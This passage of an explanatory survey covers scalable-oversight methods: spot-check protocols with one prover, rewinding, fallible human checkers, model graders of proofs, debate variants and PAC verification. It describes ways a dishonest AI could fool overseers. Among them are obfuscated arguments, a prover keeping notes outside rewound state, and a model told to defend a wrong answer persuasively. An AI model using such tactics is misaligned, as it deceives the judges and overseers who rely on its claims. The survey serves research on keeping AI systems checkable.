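This rewriting needs a formula for every step. No formula determines whether a contract clause is fair, so theorists model that kind of judgement as an *oracle*, a black box that answers a question in one step. A result *relativizes* if it still holds when the computation can consult any oracle. IP = PSPACE does not relativize. Debate between two AIs does, but it depends on one of them being truthful.

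Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, ask what an overseer can do with only one prover. They imagine training a model to write long legal contracts, where a human expert would have to read every passage to judge a single draft. They want a method that needs only a few of the expert's judgements. Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan proved in 2025 that no such method works for every computation. The intuition, as with spot checks, is that the overseer has to check all of the oracle's answers if the output depends on every one being right.

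Chen and colleagues get round this by restricting the problem. One restriction is that the computation must be *ε*-robust, meaning that its output stays the same if up to a fraction *ε* of the oracle's answers change. Their most economical protocol for this case has four steps:

1. The prover runs the whole computation, lists every question for the human and the human's answer, and sends the overseer a short digital fingerprint of the list.
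2. The prover shows, by a standard cryptographic method, that it has a list matching the fingerprint and that the answers on it lead to the claimed output.
3. The overseer picks 2/*ε* entries at random, and the prover reveals them with evidence that they match the fingerprint.
4. The overseer puts those questions to the human and rejects the claim if any answer differs.

If the claimed output is false, more than a fraction *ε* of the listed answers must be wrong, and the sample misses them all with probability at most about 13.5%. Repeating the protocol lowers this probability. When *ε* is 5%, each run takes 40 human judgements, however long the computation is. The fingerprint stops the prover from making up convenient entries after learning which ones the overseer will check.

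This version is sound only against provers with limited computing power. Chen and colleagues also give a version that is sound against any prover, but it needs more judgements when some questions depend on the answers to earlier ones, roughly *d*/*ε* for *d* layers of such questions.

It is an open question how many real tasks are robust in this sense. Chen and colleagues argue that people make mistakes, so a conclusion that changes with a few of their answers isn't very meaningful. They suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, for example by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This may not be enough when a conclusion depends on every one of many parts. Suppose a contract is acceptable only if each of its 1,000 clauses is, and five people judge every clause. Three changed answers out of 5,000 can then reverse the verdict on one clause and therefore on the contract.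 The conclusion is safe against only two changed answers, so *ε* is 0.04% and the protocol needs 5,000 judgements, as many as if all five people judged every clause.

The other restriction is on the oracle, whose answers must follow a low-degree polynomial. The overseer then needs to query it only once. The prover encodes all the questions in one polynomial and all the answers in another, and the overseer compares the two with the oracle at a random point. A database can be extended to answer such queries. A human expert could not answer them, because a random point is a mathematical blend of many questions. The result is therefore more useful for checking claims against a large dataset than for reducing the number of human judgements needed.

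In both cases, the overseer needs a description of the computation and can lack only the resources to run it. Chen and colleagues leave open how to check tasks that the overseer would not know how to do.

### Rewinding the prover

An overseer who controls the computer running the prover has another way to stop the prover from adapting one answer to fit another. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026), the overseer saves the model's state and restores it before each question, so the model answers each question with no memory of the others. This replaces the fingerprint and makes the protocol sound against provers with unlimited computing power. The protocol still requires a robust computation, and the number of human judgements is still proportional to 1/*ε*.

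Avoiding cryptography may be an advantage. In October 2026, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are, with a proof that Lean checked. Guan and colleagues cite this refutation as a reason to be wary of basing oversight on unproven assumptions.

One test of the protocol used images of handwritten digits. A small classifier replaced the human as the oracle. It receives only six pixels of an image and identifies the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. The computation runs the classifier on many random sets of six pixels and takes a majority vote on whether the image is, say, a 5. As the number of votes grew from 256 to about 67 million, the overseer's typical number of queries stayed between 74 and 80, with less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a false result. At the largest size, the overseer took 1.9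 milliseconds, compared with 16 milliseconds for counting the votes directly. The prover took about 60 times as long as a direct count.

The test shows that the protocol runs and that the number of queries stays flat, but it is a very easy case. Guan and colleagues chose 50 images on which the vote was already robust. They point out that the overseer could have estimated the majority without the prover by sampling about as many votes. The protocol is needed when a computation does something more complicated with the answers or uses them to choose later questions, and the experiment includes neither. The experiment also doesn't count the work of saving and restoring the prover, which for a large model means copying its state before every question.

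The method fails if the prover can store notes somewhere the overseer does not rewind. An AI agent with access to the internet or a shared file system might well be able to do this.

### Overseers who make mistakes

Chen and colleagues define the human's answers as correct in their protocols. Zhang and colleagues instead assume the human can make mistakes, and work out how many checks the human should do.

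In their model, the overseer keeps a running score that starts at 1. If a false claim passes a check with probability at most *q*, each pass multiplies the score by 1/*q*. The overseer rejects the claim if it fails any check and accepts it once the score reaches 20, which keeps the risk of accepting a false claim at or below 5%. With Freivalds' test and perfect arithmetic, *q* is 1/2, so the score doubles with each pass and five passes are enough.

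Suppose the overseer carries out each check correctly only 90% of the time and, in the worst case, a botched check always passes a false claim. Then *q* rises to 0.55, and five passes bring the score to 19.9, so a sixth is needed. If botched checks instead fail true claims, a true claim has only a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of passing all six.

Zhang and colleagues prove two theorems about this procedure. The first is that the overseer accepts a false claim with probability no higher than the chosen risk, whatever the prover does. This holds even if the overseer chooses questions based on earlier answers, provided that the limit on each check still holds. The second theorem gives a minimum probability of accepting a true claim, assuming the overseer has time for enough rounds to reach the required score. This minimum is the product, across all rounds, of the probability that the model answers adequately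 and the probability that the human checks the answer correctly.

The range of workable review lengths can be very narrow. In one example, Zhang and colleagues aim to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones, and assume that a person carries out each Freivalds check correctly about 99% of the time. Four checks accept too many false claims and six reject too many true ones, so only five checks meet both targets. Multiplying the matrices in full would expose every error if done perfectly, but under these assumptions a person makes a mistake in this longer task 6.2% of the time, which exceeds the 5% limit.

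Nobody has measured these error rates in people. Even an average success rate wouldn't be enough, because a hostile prover could give accurate answers in a form that is unusually hard to check. Older experiments also suggest that small checks can be hard. In 2020 William Saunders and colleagues tested *factored evaluation*, in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. According to Zhang and colleagues, the judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

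Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which a weaker language model, the verifier, questions a stronger one, the prover. The verifier can accept the answer, reject it or challenge the weakest part of the argument, and the prover can change its answer. The simulations use the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond and 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test covering many subjects. The table shows how often the prover kept its first answer and the verifier accepted it.

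| Test | Prover and verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 (38%) | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
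| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

Questioning helped Haiku tell right answers from wrong ones on GPQA Diamond but not on the harder test, where it accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims and so challenged only the parts it partly understood. In a separate test on GPQA Diamond, they told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer, and Haiku accepted it in 12 of 198 cases. When they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 18 cases, an increase that could be due to chance.

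The theorems do not cover these simulations, because the verifiers chose their own questions and followed no scoring rule. The results are evidence about free-form questioning, which is how most people use a language model. Such questioning seems to help when the verifier knows the subject fairly well, and to offer little protection otherwise.

### Grading proofs in ordinary language

An overseer who can't read a long proof may ask another model to grade it. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tested 20 models on this task. They took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted errors in them, such as using a lemma without justification. Two human experts each graded the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7.

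The two experts agreed with each other more than any model agreed with them. Their agreement score was 0.76, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They gave the same grade 58% of the time and came within one point 85% of the time. Even experts with a marking scheme often disagree about how serious an error is. Pass-or-fail decisions are easier, and Ospanov and colleagues cite agreement of about 90% in competitions that grade this way.

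They also improved the models' grading without retraining. In their method, a model writes a defence of every possible grade, then repeatedly judges how fair each defence is, giving more attention to the most likely grades. This raised agreement with the experts by 26.4% over the best earlier method.

Using a more powerful grader may not help much. *QED-Nano* (2026), a project to train a small model to prove theorems, compared candidate graders on 438 human-marked solutions and found minimal differences between the graders. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that the best cheap models matched leading ones on pass-or-fail decisions at 1–10% of the cost. These results are compatible with the gap that Ospanov and colleagues found, since graders can be equally good and still all fall short of experts. Competition problems come with reference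 solutions and marking schemes, which an overseer judging new mathematics would not have.

Combining several verdicts again involves a trade-off between soundness and completeness. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging*, accepted proofs were more often correct when every verdict had to be a pass, but a majority vote accepted more of the correct proofs. Requiring unanimity gives little protection against an error that the graders tend to miss together. If none of them notices a wrong sign, for example, the proof passes under either rule.

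## Long arguments attacked by a second AI in debate

An overseer who checks a random sample of steps will usually miss a single wrong one in a thousand, but a second AI that has found the mistake can tell the overseer where to look. In debate, two AIs argue for different answers to a question, and a judge decides which of them wins. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way to train models. Only one debater can win, so each has a reason to look for the weakest point in the other's case.

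"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two AIs debating where someone should go on holiday. The first, Alice, says Alaska. The second, Bob, says Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each reply brings in a fact that the last one left out, which helps the judge check for omissions. The debaters follow one line of argument rather than listing everything relevant to the choice, and a debater who abandons that line, say by switching to Hawaii, loses.

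Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They treat whether this holds in any particular setting as an empirical question. Much of the later theory is an attempt to find rules of debate that make it true.

### Debaters with unlimited computing power

Irving and colleagues proved that if the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, a judge limited to quick computations can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory.

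The proof builds up from simpler cases. A judge working alone can decide only problems that are quick to solve. If one AI proposes an answer, the judge can also decide problems whose answers are quick to check, such as a sudoku. If a second AI may reply, the judge can decide whether some proposal survives every possible reply. Each further round adds another proposal or reply to consider, as in a board game where White has a move such that, whatever Black does, White has another good move. When the number of rounds can grow with the size of the question, the judge can decide every problem in PSPACE.

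Counting primes shows how a short debate can settle a very long calculation. There are six primes up to 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose Alice claims seven. She must split her total between the two halves of the range, and she claims four primes in 1–8 and three in 9–16. Bob knows that the upper half contains only two, so he points to it. Alice splits her three into one in 9–12 and two in 13–16, and Bob points to 13–16. She then claims one prime in 13–14 and one in 15–16, and Bob points to 15–16. Finally, she must say which of the two numbers is prime. She says 15, and the judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5.

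A false total always means a false count for at least one half, wherever Alice puts the extra prime. The debate takes four rounds for 16 numbers and about 333 for all numbers of up to 100 digits. The judge only has to add two numbers in each round and test one number at the end.

But Bob has to know how many primes each half contains. For numbers of up to 100 digits, the best counting method Irving and colleagues cite would take around 10⁵⁰ steps. The theorem shows that the judge's limits need not restrict what debate can settle, but it assumes debaters far more powerful than any real model.

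### Doubly-efficient debate

When computing power is limited, a dishonest debater might win by making false claims that take much more work to refute than to invent. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents rules under which the honest debater needs only slightly more computation than it takes to solve the problem. The debate is "doubly efficient" because the honest debater and the judge both do little work.

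*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a post about this research, gives the example of reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions tell the AI to search for studies, discard any with clear flaws, and combine the rest statistically. Deciding whether a flaw is clear takes human judgement, and a long review may call for thousands of such decisions. The debate has three steps:

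1. Alice carries out the whole review and writes down every step. Where the instructions call for human judgement, she predicts what a person would say.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step alone, putting at most one question to a human. Alice wins if the step is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

Bob can find any mistake Alice has made by doing the same review and comparing the results. If she has made none, every step he might choose will pass. The honest debater therefore wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Because Bob needs to find only one error, the method works for arguments that a single error can ruin, which random sampling handles badly.

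People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also designed a version of debate that allows for this. Alice states the probability that a person would say yes, and the debaters jointly draw an answer with that probability. If Bob challenges her figure, the judge asks people the question repeatedly to estimate the true probability. The proof of this version is available in Lean.

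The judge may have very little to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits of a debate that a judge must inspect. For a computation with about a billion logic gates (the basic operations of a digital circuit), the judge needs to inspect only 33 bits. Thirty identify the gate that Bob objects to, and the other three give Alice's values for its output and two inputs. This count covers only reading, though, and a question about human judgement can be hard to answer even when it takes few bits to locate.

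All these guarantees assume that the computation breaks into steps a human could judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this a key limitation of doubly-efficient debate. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a defence based on the extended Church–Turing thesis. Under this thesis, an ordinary computer can simulate any other computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. An AI's reasoning and a human's judgement are both computations, so a version of the AI's reasoning in human-sized steps should exist and be at most polynomially longer. That could still be far too long to check, because if the length grows as the square of the original, a million steps for the AI become a trillion for the human.

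### What the AI has learned and the human has not

A model trained on millions of papers might recognise a flawed study immediately, even though a full justification would take a person 1,000 steps to follow. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* represents this with a second oracle. The first stands for human judgement, as before. The second stands for what the debaters have learned, and can answer some questions that humans cannot. Either oracle can also return "I don't know". The model assumes that a known procedure can expand each learned answer into a longer series of steps that humans can judge. (Whether intuitive judgement really can be expanded like this is a separate question.)

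Suppose the caffeine review uses 1,000 learned judgements, each of which expands into 1,000 human-sized steps. Writing everything out would take a million steps. A recursive debate tries to avoid writing most of them. Alice writes the short version, with 1,000 learned judgements, and Bob points to one he thinks is wrong. Alice expands only that judgement into 1,000 steps, Bob points to one of those, and the judge checks it. Alice has written 2,000 steps, and further levels of recursion would save more.

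The protocol fails when Alice claims to know things that neither debater knows. She can build her short version from questions that the second oracle answers with "I don't know", and write a confident answer to each. If exactly one answer is false, Bob can't tell which one to challenge. He would have to expand all 1,000, which eliminates the saving.

One proposed remedy lets Bob test Alice with a similar question whose answer he secretly knows. For example, if Alice claims she can tell whether a large number has a factor in a certain range, Bob can multiply two primes he has chosen and ask a fresh copy of Alice about the product. If the copy answers wrongly, Bob has shown that Alice's claim is false.

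This works only if Bob can make test questions that Alice can't tell apart from real ones, and for some problems he can't. One example is finding an input that a cryptographic hash function, a scrambling procedure designed to be hard to reverse, turns into an output of a required form. Bob would have to solve the problem himself to make a question with a known answer.

### Obfuscated arguments

When Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges, they found that people can easily produce such arguments. The questions were physics problems about things like icebergs, a train on a circular track, and a ball on a string. The judges were online workers who had answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly but missed at least one easy physics question, so that they would need the debaters' help.

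Dishonest debaters first tried simpler tricks, and Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to stop them. For example, some debaters made an ambiguous claim and later chose whichever meaning suited them. In the remedy, called cross-examination, a saved copy of the debater that has not seen the later debate answers questions about the claim. With human debaters, a teammate who had read only the earlier part of the debate took the copy's place.

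"Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem" offers no remedy for an *obfuscated argument*, a long argument that both debaters know contains an error but in which neither can locate it. Its example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes. The honest debater argues that a reliable test shows the number isn't prime, so it must have smaller factors. The dishonest debater picks a number *X* and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. At least one of these claims must be wrong, but if the honest debater could reliably tell which, it could also factor RSA-2048. Splitting each range in two another 19 times gives about a million claims, at most two of them false.

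Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular example would defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is known to be much harder than testing for primes. The physics arguments were harder to expose because they looked like ordinary explanations. The recipe for making one starts with the answer the debater has to defend:

1. Choose a relevant subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong.
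2. Make sure that it would support the answer, and that an honest debater might plausibly have made it.
3. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer.
4. Defend each of these two claims in the same way.

Suppose both debaters know from a secret load test that a bridge can't carry a 40-tonne lorry, but neither knows why. The dishonest debater claims that the steel is sound, and that if the steel is sound, the bridge will carry the lorry. One of these claims must be false: the first if the steel has rusted, the second if it hasn't. The dishonest debater can keep splitting each claim in two this way. After ten rounds in all, only one of the 1,024 claims is false, so each looks about 99.9% likely to be true.

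Honest arguments can look much like dishonest ones. Barnes and Christiano give two honest arguments that each already contain about 30 claims with fewer than half of their branches expanded. The debaters' confidence in the final claims differed little, at most 100% against 96%, and a judge often needed to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano doubt that anyone could judge so finely. If an argument has 60 claims and each is independently 99% likely to be right, the chance that all are right is only 55%.

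Whether a long argument is sound or flawed, the judge sees one debater call it sound and the other say it has a flaw somewhere but can't say where. Almost every step the judge checks will be correct. An experienced debater may sense that a dishonest argument approaches the problem in an oddly messy way, but this sense comes from having solved many similar problems and is hard to justify step by step.

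The evidence for this consists of worked examples, with no figures for how often judges chose the wrong answer. Barnes and Christiano report that, as far as they could tell, they could construct such arguments for every physics question they were studying. They were less sure that obfuscation added much in free-form debates, because a dishonest debater already had many other ways to confuse the judge.

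Some researchers had hoped that debate could establish any conclusion supported by an argument whose steps are small enough for a human to judge, even if the argument is exponentially long. They now think that debaters with limited computing power can establish only conclusions that the debaters could verify themselves. In complexity terms, they expect such debates to reach only MA, the class of problems for which a verifier can quickly check a single written proof with the help of random choices. If the whole argument is short enough to write out, a model trained to imitate a human checker could simply read it all.

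### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, assigns probabilities to them but doesn't have to say which is false. Alice then has to find a probability that is wrong.

Suppose Alice makes 100 subclaims and both debaters know that exactly one is false, but not which. Bob gives each a 99% chance of being true, but says they can't all be true, so the conclusion is false. If Alice picks a subclaim at random and says 99% is too low, she has a 99% chance of gaining 0.01 because the subclaim is true, and a 1% chance of losing 0.99 because it is false. On average she gains nothing. She can gain from her obfuscated argument only if she knows more than Bob about where the error is.

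The full protocol runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the main question yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the right answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest estimate is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for every combination of answers to the subclaims.
4. A trusted random draw picks one combination. If it implies an answer that differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction Alice named, she gains. If it differs in the other direction, she loses.
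5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the debate continues on that. At the last level, human judgement replaces the random draw.

The draws test whether Bob is consistent. If he gives a false estimate at the start, he must either contradict it later or keep to it until a human judgement exposes him. The stakes rise each round, so an honest Alice wins more when Bob is caught than she lost earlier.

An honest Alice is certain to do well on average only if her argument is stable. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, for every small probability *ε*, the conclusion has at most a *ρε* chance of changing when each subclaim has at most an *ε* chance of being changed from its correct answer. This must hold however the changes are correlated. A small *ρ* means that slight doubts about the subclaims cannot add up to serious doubt about the conclusion.

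If a proof needs all of its 1,000 steps and one random step is wrong, each step has only a 0.1% chance of being the wrong one, but the conclusion certainly fails, so *ρ* is 1,000. If the proof is instead correct, Bob can dishonestly say that one unknown step is wrong, give every step a 99.9% chance of being right, and still reject the conclusion. Alice knows that each estimate should be 100%, but she can gain only 0.001 by saying so. An honest Bob would give the same figures for an obfuscated argument, so the protocol can't distinguish the two arguments.

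An argument with many supports does much better. Suppose 66 of 99 studies support a drug, and the debate is over whether most of them do. To overturn the majority, Bob has to treat at least 17 of the 66 as wrong. However he spreads the doubt, he must give at least one of the 66 at least a 17/66 chance of being wrong, or about 26%. Alice can point to that study and win a substantial reward, and *ρ* is only 66/17, or about 3.9.

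The supports don't have to be independent for this to work. If one shared mistake makes all 66 studies wrong, Alice's argument is still stable, and examining any one of them could reveal the mistake. The margin matters more than the number of supports. If only 50 of the 99 studies support the drug, a single change reverses the majority, and *ρ* rises to 50.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues require stability only for completeness. If Alice's argument is false, an estimator can keep her average reward low even if the argument is unstable. But Alice may lose with a true argument if every version she can produce is fragile. Like Chen and colleagues, who designed the single-prover protocols, they think fragile arguments that rest on human judgement deserve distrust anyway. For mathematical subclaims, they suggest asking for Lean proofs instead. This doesn't help with fragile arguments whose steps can't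 be written in Lean, such as an argument that all 1,000 clauses of a contract are acceptable.

The soundness result is also limited to Alice's average reward over many questions, so it does not guarantee the right verdict on each one. Bob's computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, by a factor of 2^(3*q*) for *q* subclaims. For ten subclaims this factor is about a billion, so Alice would have to introduce the 99 studies in small groups over several rounds, and each round would have to be stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a good estimator exists by using the true answers to construct one, but training would have to find one without them.

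The first version of the theorem defined stability in a way that made the main proof wrong. Three researchers corrected the error and became co-authors, and the revised paper appeared in July 2026.

### Replies from 2026

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same stable arguments. Alice divides her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob either shows that her argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim at random for the next round. A human judges the last round.

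In the drug example, if Alice falsely claims that most of the 99 studies support the drug and labels 66 as favourable, at least 17 of those labels must be wrong. Bob has at least a 26% chance of picking a wrong one, even if he doesn't know which they are. In general, Bob follows an error down one level with probability at least 1/*ρ*, so a debate with *d* levels exposes a false answer with probability at least 1/*ρᵈ*. The table applies this to debates with three levels and 99 subclaims at each.

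| Argument at each level | *ρ* | Debates needed for a 95% chance of exposing a false answer |
|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 subclaims true, majority needed | 3.9 | 174 |
| 50 of 99 subclaims true, majority needed | 50 | about 374,000 |
| All 99 subclaims needed | 99 | about 2.9 million |

Each debate ends with one human judgement. For the argument that needs every subclaim, checking all 970,299 bottom-level claims would take fewer judgements than holding the debates.

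This protocol improves on prover-estimator debate because it works on every individual question, makes honesty each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and no longer requires Bob to estimate probabilities. But the second AI contributes much less than in the original proposal, where it found the false step. Here it only has to understand the argument's structure well enough to sample from it, which makes debate similar to spot-checking a single prover.

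Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can learn about human judgement only by asking questions. Finding the flaw takes a number of questions proportional to *ρᵈ*, even if Bob is honest and works with the judge. They suggest that a new protocol might get round this limit by using Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, or by assuming something about the structure of human judgement.

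Other replies question the set-up of debate. Chen and colleagues doubt that the two AIs will be equally able and that one of them will be truthful. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object that most of the theory assumes the debaters already know how the judge will decide. In their model, the debaters start with a set of possible judges and must work out the true answers from successive verdicts. Some problems in this model are impossible to learn if the debaters oppose each other, but can be learned with only a fixed number of mistakes if they cooperate. A debater who cares only about winning has no reason to choose arguments that make the verdict informative.

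Lechner and colleagues also show that a judge's errors can multiply. In ordinary online learning, where a learner sees the correct label after each guess, *k* wrong labels add roughly *k* mistakes. For debate, they construct problems on which the best learner makes *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, but a number proportional to *d* times *k* when *k* verdicts are wrong. With *d* at 10, a hundred wrong verdicts could cause on the order of a thousand mistakes. These problems are worst cases built for a proof, and real problems may lead to fewer mistakes, but the worst cases show that a low error rate in judging does not guarantee a low error rate in what the debaters learn.

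## Induction from data

Proof checking, spot checks and debate all test whether a conclusion follows from stated steps, but the steps of an induction cannot guarantee its conclusion. Observed cases give a claim *inductive support* when they make it more likely to hold for unobserved cases, without ensuring that it does. For example, the bridge deck could still fail under the next lorry, despite the county engineer's record of 1,200 safe crossings.

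A step check can't rule that out. Norton's inferences about mortal men and Greek men have the same form, so a check of form alone would give both the same result. The prover could turn the argument into a valid deduction by adding the premise that the next lorry will fare like the others. But the engineer would then have to decide whether to believe that premise, and much of the evidence for it is the same 1,200 crossings.

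### Testing a rule on fresh cases

An overseer can often learn more by testing a rule than by examining the argument for it. Suppose a model has analyzed half a million inspection records and produced a rule that predicts which bridges will need major repairs within a year. The overseer picks *n* bridges at random from records the model has not seen, looks up what happened to them, and counts the rule's mistakes.

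Under Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963, the probability that the error rate from this count differs from the true one by *ε* or more is at most 2*e*^(−2*nε*²). For a margin of 5 percentage points and 95% confidence, *n* must be at least ln 40 ÷ (2 × 0.05²), or 738 bridges.

The formula has no term for the rule's complexity, so 738 cases would be enough whether the rule is one line long or a neural network with a trillion parameters. But halving the margin to 2.5 points takes four times as many cases. The inequality is proved by deduction, which a proof assistant could check. The only inductive part left is the premise that the 738 bridges are a random sample of those on which people will use the rule.

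The test cases must be fresh because a rule that stored all half a million records would make no mistakes on those records. Reusing one set of test cases causes a milder form of the same problem. If the prover submits 1,000 rules and the overseer keeps the one with the best score, that score may be partly due to luck. To estimate all 1,000 error rates to within 5 percentage points at once, with 95% confidence, the overseer needs 2,120 cases.

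Learning a rule takes far more data, because the learner has to choose among all the rules in some class. The usual measure of a class's complexity is its VC dimension, *d*, the size of the largest set of cases for which the class contains a rule matching every possible pattern of yes and no answers. Rules of the form "a bridge needs repair once it reaches age *t*" have a VC dimension of 1, because some cut-off gives either answer for a single bridge, but no cut-off says that the younger of two bridges needs repair and the older doesn't.

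A learner needs a number of cases roughly proportional to *d*/*ε*² to find a rule whose error is within *ε* of the best in its class. With *d* at 10,000 and *ε* at 5 percentage points, that is about four million, up to a constant factor. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (2026) gives a method that matches the known lower bounds up to such a factor, so a better algorithm could reduce the number of cases by at most a constant factor.

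An overseer can learn little about rare disasters from average error, but can limit how common they might be with the same calculation used for spot-checking the steps of an argument. After 3,000 clean trials, the overseer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000, because a system that failed that often would get through them all only about 5% of the time. In general, the limit after *n* clean trials is about 3/*n*, so if the 1,200 lorries were a random sample, the overseer could be equally confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 400. Showing that a failure happens less than once in a million trials takes about three million clean ones.

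A system can pass a long test and still fail soon after people start to rely on it. If it fails at random, on average once in 30,000 cases, it has a 90% chance of passing 3,000 test cases without failing, and then a 63% chance of failing at least once in the next 30,000.

### Checking that a rule is close to the best

Suppose the test shows that the repair rule is wrong 20% of the time. That may be the best any rule of its kind can do, or the prover may have been careless or may be hiding a better one. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) introduced PAC ("probably approximately correct") verification to settle this. Whatever the prover does, the overseer should accept only a rule whose error is within *ε* of the best in an agreed class, and checking the rule should take fewer cases than learning it.

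If some rule in the class makes no mistakes, the overseer only has to measure the error of the proposed rule. Otherwise the prover also has to show that every other rule is fairly bad. For age cut-offs, two percentages are enough. Suppose the prover recommends repairing bridges that are 40 or older, and reports that 10% of all bridges are younger than 40 and need repair, while another 10% are 40 or older and do not. This rule is wrong about 20% of bridges. Any lower cut-off would still flag all the sound old bridges, and any higher one would still miss all the faulty young ones. Every cut-off is therefore wrong about at least 10% of bridges, so the recommended rule makes at most twice as many mistakes as the best one. The overseer can check the two percentages on a few hundred bridges.

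Suppose there are *d* types of bridge, each with its own cut-off, and the prover supplies two figures for every type. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the overseer can check them all with about √*d* cases, by testing whether a sample fits the whole list instead of estimating each figure separately. Learning the cut-offs takes about *d* cases. With a million types, checking takes thousands of cases, compared with millions for learning, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

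No class allows a larger saving. Mutreja and Shafer (2022) proved in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* that the overseer always needs at least on the order of √*d* cases. Their proof compares two situations, each with *d* bridges and a class that contains a rule for every pattern of answers. In the first, each bridge has a fixed answer, so some rule is perfect. In the second, a coin toss decides the answer each time a bridge comes up, so no rule is right more than half the time. An overseer who has seen no bridge twice can't distinguish the two. When a perfect rule exists, a dishonest prover can therefore act as if the answers were coin tosses and present a useless rule as the best available. Only repeats can expose this, and they become likely after about √*d* draws, just as a group of 23 people probably includes two with the same birthday.

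Mutreja and Shafer also reached this limit for unions of *d* intervals, such as "needs repair between ages 20 and 30 or between 45 and 60", and removed the factor of two. But their honest prover needs around *d*² cases, more than it would take to learn the rule. The protocol makes sense if data are easy for the prover to get and hard for the overseer to get.

For some classes of rules, the overseer needs almost as many cases to check a rule as to learn one. Goldwasser and colleagues construct a class in which every rule outputs yes for exactly half of a list of items. If the right answer is always yes, each rule is wrong on the other half, and the best rule is the one whose mistakes fall on the items that come up least often. The overseer has to find out which items are rare, and this takes as many cases as learning does, up to a logarithmic factor.

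Later papers find more classes of rules for which a prover's help reduces the overseer's work. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) covers rules that depend on only *k* of *n* yes-or-no features. The overseer needs about 2*ᵏ* cases, however large *n* is, so if repairs depend on five measurements out of 10,000, the other 9,995 don't increase the number of cases needed. However, the result assumes that every combination of features is equally common, which is rarely true of real data, and that the prover can look up the answer for any combination.

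*Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) slightly further reduced the number of cases the overseer needs for intervals. It also gave the first reduction for unions of *k* separate rectangles, which describe rules with several measurements. For these, the overseer needs about *k*^(6/7) cases times a power of the logarithm of *k*. In two dimensions, ignoring constants, the logarithmic factor cancels the reduction until *k* passes about 10²⁴, so the result matters for theory but not yet in practice.

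An overseer may also have weaker access to the world than the prover. For example, a drug company can run any experiment it chooses, while a regulator sees only the patients who turn up. Goldwasser and colleagues give a method for a broad class of rules that includes decision trees. The overseer asks the prover for experimental results and mixes in requests whose answers it already knows from its own random cases. The prover can't tell which requests are tests, so it risks being caught whenever it lies.

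### When fresh cases or known answers are missing

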